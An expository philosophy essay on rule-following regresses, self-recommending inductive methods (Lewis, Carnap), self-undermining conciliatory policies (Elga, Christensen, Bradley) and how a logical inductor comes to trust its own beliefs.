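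Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) describes a pupil who has learned to add 2 repeatedly. He gets everything right up to 1,000, then writes 1,004, 1,008, 1,012. When the teacher objects, the pupil says he is going on in the same way. The teacher could explain how to interpret "add 2", but the pupil could misunderstand the explanation too. Wittgenstein thought there must be a way of grasping a rule that isn't another interpretation of it, and that this grasp shows in what a person does.

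### What the regress supports

People have drawn at least three conclusions from arguments like these:

- Some of an agent's competence doesn't consist of stated rules that it consults.
- No rule could describe that competence.
- No algorithm could produce it.

The regress supports only the claim about stated rules. If people had to consult a statement before every step of reasoning, they would never begin. People do reason, so they must sometimes take a step without consulting anything.

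A computer program shows why the other claims don't follow. Suppose it stores the sentences "A and B" and "if A and B, then Z", and has a procedure that looks for any pair of sentences of the form "P" and "if P, then Q" and adds Q to the store. The program will add Z. If a programmer replaces the procedure with a stored sentence that describes it, the program will do nothing, however many such sentences she adds. The program's ability to infer Z came from the procedure, not from any stored sentence. Yet the procedure is an algorithm, and the programmer can describe it in one line.

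A rule can also describe a person's skill even if that person couldn't state the rule. At a given angle of lean, a cyclist has to steer a curve whose radius is proportional to the square of her speed. Most cyclists conform to this rule without having heard of it.

Fandom's *What the tortoise said to achilles* quotes the philosopher Peter Winch, who took Carroll's dialogue to show that a human activity "can never be summed up in a set of explicit precepts". The regress in the dialogue supports him if he meant that precepts alone won't give a beginner the skill, but not if he meant that nobody could describe the skill correctly. Wittgenstein's pupil doesn't support that stronger claim either, because his answers up to 1,000 fit both "add 2" and the odd rule he seems to be following, so more than one rule describes what he has done.

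Putnam's argument shows that every algorithm fails on some sequence, but not that people succeed on that sequence. It therefore doesn't establish that no algorithm could produce good judgement.

The regress limits what a complete account of reasoning could be, because no text could guide a reader who had no ability to apply it. A universalist can accept this, since a machine that runs the universalist's rules would have that ability built in. But whatever is built in could be wrong, and the agent would need some way to find out. It could try using its method to assess the method itself.

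### Methods that recommend themselves

In *Immodest Inductive Methods*, David Lewis (1971) pointed out that an agent can use an inductive method to estimate anything, including how accurate inductive methods are. He called a method immodest if, by its own estimate, no rival is more accurate. He compared the situation to consumer magazines that rank consumer magazines, where a reader must already know which magazine to trust before relying on its rankings to choose one.

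Lewis considered immodesty necessary for stable trust in a method, though far from sufficient. A lack of immodesty is a good reason for distrust, because someone who wants accuracy and trusts a method that implies a rival is more accurate should switch to the rival. But immodesty is not a good reason to trust a method, since Salmon's psychic, who uses a crystal ball to justify crystal gazing, has an immodest method too.

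Whether a method supports its own use depends on how the agent measures accuracy. Suppose a forecaster thinks the chance of rain is 0.7. She can calculate her expected penalty for announcing 0.7 and for announcing that rain is certain. The error is again the gap between the forecast and the outcome.

| Forecast | Expected penalty if it is the squared error | Expected penalty if it is the error itself |
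|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.42 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

A forecaster will recommend her own forecast if the penalty is the squared error, but she will recommend a colleague who exaggerates if it is the absolute error.

Lewis studied a family of methods from Carnap's work. Suppose there are k kinds of thing, and n of the s things in a sample are of one kind. Each method in the family gives this probability that the next thing is of that kind:

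(n + λ/k) / (s + λ)

The number λ sets how slowly the probabilities change in response to evidence. With two kinds and λ = 2, the method gives Laplace's formula. With λ = 0, a kind's probability is its share of the sample, so an agent that has seen only one raven, a black one, is certain that the next will be black.

Like Carnap, Lewis measured a method's accuracy by its average squared error in estimating, from small samples, how common each kind is in the whole population. He proved that, given a description of any sample, exactly one value of λ is immodest. This seemed to solve the problem of choosing a method, but the immodest value is 0 if the agent has no evidence yet or has seen things of only one kind.

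With no evidence, Lewis's equations reduce to a short formula for the value that a method recommends in a population of N things:

recommended λ = λ × (N − 1) / (N + λ)

In a population of 100, Laplace's formula recommends a λ of about 1.94. A method with that value recommends about 1.89, and each later recommendation is lower still. Only λ = 0 recommends itself, and an agent that used it would be certain, before seeing anything, that any two things are of the same kind.

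Lewis thought it would be plainly unreasonable to use that method. He also wanted to keep immodesty, because someone who trusts a method that recommends a rival has no good reason for not switching. If both judgements are right and Carnap's other assumptions stand, no method is acceptable for some bodies of evidence. Lewis noted that this is worse than ordinary scepticism, which claims only that there is no good reason to adopt any particular method. He preferred to look for another measure of accuracy.

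Lewis seems right to have rejected Carnap's measure, but none of the methods he was comparing could have led him to reject it, because every estimate they produced assumed it. He rejected it because he could see, without using any of those methods, that the winning method was absurd.

### Policies that undermine themselves

*How to disagree about how to disagree* (Elga 2010) applies a similar argument to disagreement. According to conciliatory views, a person who learns that an equally capable friend has judged the same evidence differently should move towards the friend's opinion. But some philosophers, including Weatherson, reject conciliatory views, so a conciliatory person has to decide how far to move towards their opinion on whether those views are right.

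*Epistemic Modesty Defended* (Christensen 2013) shows how applying a rule to itself can become unstable. Connie is 99 percent confident that people should conciliate, meaning that they should move toward the opinion of an equal who disagrees. Steadman, whom she considers her equal, is just as confident that people should stand firm, so she conciliates and drops to about 50 percent. She now thinks there is an even chance that she should have stayed at 99 percent. If she averages the advice of the two rules, weighted by how likely she thinks each is to be right, she rises to about 75 percent. Conciliating then gets more weight, so she drops to about 62 percent, which changes the weights again.

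There is a value at which she can stop. Suppose, to simplify, that standing firm would leave her at 100 percent. If c is her final credence in conciliation, it has to satisfy:

c = c × 0.5 + (1 − c) × 1

The solution is 2/3. Christensen still finds the reasoning strange, because the more Connie believes in conciliation, the more the calculation lowers her belief in it.

Elga himself objects that conciliatory views give inconsistent advice. Suppose method M prescribes one belief after lightning followed by a rainbow, method N prescribes an incompatible one, and M also requires switching to N after lightning. An agent that sees lightning and then a rainbow can't do everything M requires. Elga concludes that a fundamental policy, one that no other policy governs, "must be dogmatic with respect to its own correctness". He therefore recommends being conciliatory on most subjects but not about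 how to respond to disagreement.

This exemption may look arbitrary. Elga imagines a reader who complains that the magazine *Consumer Reports* has ranked itself the best consumer magazine for 28 years in a row. The editors can reply that when they recommend a toaster, they present the recommendation as a good one, so they can't consistently say that a magazine with contrary recommendations is better.

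### Whether such a policy can learn that it is wrong

An agent with a fixed policy can still revise nearly everything else. The policy "Use M, but switch to N after lightning" is consistent if M is only a subordinate rule. Schurz's meta-inductivist works this way, since its rule for comparing the track records of its methods never changes. Such an agent can discover that any of its methods is bad, but it can't discover in the same way that it should have compared them differently.

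In *Are There Indefeasible Epistemic Rules?*, Bradley (2019) doubts that the magazine is a good comparison. If its editor knows that a rival has a larger budget and does more testing, she should send readers to the rival. She can do this because the magazine's ratings aren't her most basic rule, and she also has views about what makes testing reliable. Elga's argument applies only to fundamental rules, and Bradley doesn't think there are any simple fundamental rules that people should never doubt.

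The philosopher Michael Titelbaum has extended Elga's approach to all the requirements of rationality, arguing that no evidence can make it rational to have a false belief about what rationality requires. Christensen finds even Elga's narrower exemption hard to accept. A person comes to accept it through ordinary philosophical reasoning, at which she knows she is only moderately reliable. If many philosophers she considers better than herself reject it, she can remain certain of it only by supposing that she is unusually reliable on this subject or was lucky.

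Elga's argument also rules out too much. It seems obvious that someone who learns she was brainwashed to hold an opinion should become less confident of it. But the opinion might be this principle itself, so the principle would be inconsistent by Elga's argument. Bryan Frances suggested that a person could stop believing a conciliatory rule but keep using it as a rule of thumb that is close to the truth. Christensen replied that the philosophers who reject the rule also deny that it is close to the truth, so the same problem arises again.

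Christensen thinks the inconsistency depends on a hidden premise. When Connie loses confidence in conciliation, the conciliatory rule doesn't require her to change her mind about anything else. She could doubt the rule and keep following it. Doing so would conflict only with a separate ideal, that a person's confidence should fit her opinion of what the evidence supports. He accepts that ideal too, and concludes that people sometimes have to violate one good ideal or another. For example, a doctor might make a correct diagnosis and then learn that she is badly short of sleep and that several rested colleagues disagree. She should become less confident, although this takes her further from what the symptoms and tests support.

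This allows people to doubt any rule, but Christensen admits that the most reasonable credences may then violate the probability axioms. For example, if an expert logician mistakenly tells someone that her proof of a logical truth is faulty, her most reasonable credence in that truth may be below 1, although the axioms require it to be 1. He doubts that any neat formula could specify how to balance the ideals.

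Bradley instead keeps the link between the two levels of belief and adds exceptions to the rules. One exception covers cases where someone has good evidence against the rule itself. Only an "Uber-rule" that covers every situation would have no exceptions, and people could rationally doubt even that one. It might also be infinitely long, in which case nobody could state it. There could then be a right response to every situation but no complete account of reasoning.

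Elga is right that an agent can't carry out conflicting instructions, so something has to determine which it follows. But the agent doesn't have to be certain that it is following the right one. The program that derives Z would keep deriving conclusions even if it also stored the sentence "this procedure is unreliable". A better program would respond to that sentence, perhaps by stopping and alerting a person, but somebody has to build that response in beforehand.

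### Beliefs as market prices

Logical induction is a mathematical model of an agent that forms beliefs about its own reasoning. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues developed it in *Logical Induction* (2016) to give sensible probabilities to mathematical claims that the agent hasn't had time to prove. The probability axioms rule out such uncertainty because they require certainty about every logical truth.

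In the model, every claim has a share that pays $1 if the claim is true. The agent's probability for the claim is the price at which it will buy or sell the share. Each day, a slow process adds theorems to a list. On day n, for example, the list might contain every theorem of arithmetic with a proof of at most n characters. The agent faces traders, which are strategies for buying and selling based on the history of prices. The agent satisfies the logical induction criterion if no efficiently computable trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. A trader is efficiently computable if the time needed to work out its trades for day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n.

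One trader might compare the price of a claim with the price of its double negation. If the prices are 40 and 50 cents, the trader buys a tenth of a share of the cheaper one and sells a tenth of a share of the more expensive one. The two shares must eventually pay the same, so the trader gains a cent whatever happens. If the gap never closed, the trader could gain a cent every day forever. An agent that satisfies the criterion must therefore close the gap eventually, even if it has no specific rule about double negation.

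The criterion weakens the requirement that nobody be able to make a Dutch book against an agent. To meet the original requirement, an agent would have to know every logical truth, since anyone who knew a digit of pi that the agent didn't could win a bet against it. The criterion allows such losses as long as no efficient strategy can exploit the agent without limit.

Garrabrant and colleagues found an algorithm that satisfies it. For any single trader, there are prices at which it wouldn't trade. The algorithm combines more and more traders into one large trader and sets each day's prices so that the large trader can't exploit them.

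This works only if trades change smoothly with prices. Consider a sentence that is true exactly when its own price is below 50 cents. If a trader bought at every price below 50 cents and sold at every other price, there would be no price at which it made no trade. But if it traded less and less as the price approached 50 cents from either side, it would make no trade at 50 cents. The sentence resembles the sequences that Putnam's argument produces, since the price is never close to the sentence's truth value. The traders can't exploit this forever, because they can read prices only to a limited precision.

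The agent also learns statistical patterns. If no efficient method can predict distant digits of pi, it will eventually assign a probability of about 10 percent to a distant digit being a 7. This partly answers Savage's worry about betting on a remote digit, because the agent can accept sensible odds without computing the digit.

### How the agent comes to trust itself

The agent also assigns probabilities to claims about its own probabilities. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that these beliefs about its beliefs become accurate, and that the agent comes to trust its future beliefs more than its current ones. For example, if the agent learned only that it would give a conjecture a probability of 0.8 next year, it would give it about 0.8 now. Next year's beliefs will come from the same method after more work, so the agent's method isn't recommending a rival, unlike the method in Elga's example.

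Mathematicians once hoped for a stronger kind of self-trust, in which a formal system would prove that it could never produce a contradiction. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that no consistent system of the relevant kind can do this. A logical inductor (an agent that satisfies the criterion) gains a weaker trust from experience. If arithmetic is consistent, then for any computable function f, however quickly it grows, the probability the agent assigns on day n to arithmetic having no proof of a contradiction of up to f(n) symbols approaches 1 as n increases. The agent never becomes certain that no such proof exists at any length.

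If an efficient program can list a series of inconsistent theories, a logical inductor will learn to distrust them promptly, even when the shortest contradictions are extremely long. An agent that trusted every theory until somebody found a contradiction would do as well on consistent theories, but it would go on trusting the inconsistent ones until their contradictions were found. The inductor's trust is therefore more valuable than blind faith, because the same process would have led it to distrust a bad theory.

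### What stays fixed

All of these guarantees concern the long run. An agent could set absurd prices for the first million days and still satisfy the criterion, because changing the prices on any finite number of days does not affect the result. The criterion therefore offers no assurance to someone who has to act this week.

Garrabrant and colleagues describe their algorithm as impractical. It wastes computing power, and they can prove only weak limits on how long it takes to learn. It also doesn't select which questions to work on. For someone who has to bet on a digit of pi, it provides a probability but doesn't assess whether computing the digit would be worth the effort.

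Some reasonable demands are beyond any method of this kind. For example, an agent's confidence in a true generalisation, such as a claim about every whole number, should approach certainty as the agent checks more cases, but no computable method can always achieve this if its beliefs also become consistent in the limit.

The criterion doesn't change either. The agent can revise its probability for any claim in its formal language, including claims about the criterion. But even if it became almost certain that the criterion was a bad standard, the algorithm would still set the next day's probabilities in the same way. The agent also can't assign a probability to a new idea that its language can't express, as with the device in Dai's argument.

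People can revise the criterion. To arrive at it, Garrabrant and colleagues collected seventeen requirements that other researchers had set for a good reasoner and worked out which ones conflicted. They then designed the algorithm to meet just two, that it be computable and that no efficient trader can exploit it, and found that ten more followed. They note that people could choose a stricter definition of efficiency, which would make the agent faster but less capable. Making that choice requires a person to weigh speed against accuracy for some purpose, and the market's prices don't measure that tradeoff.
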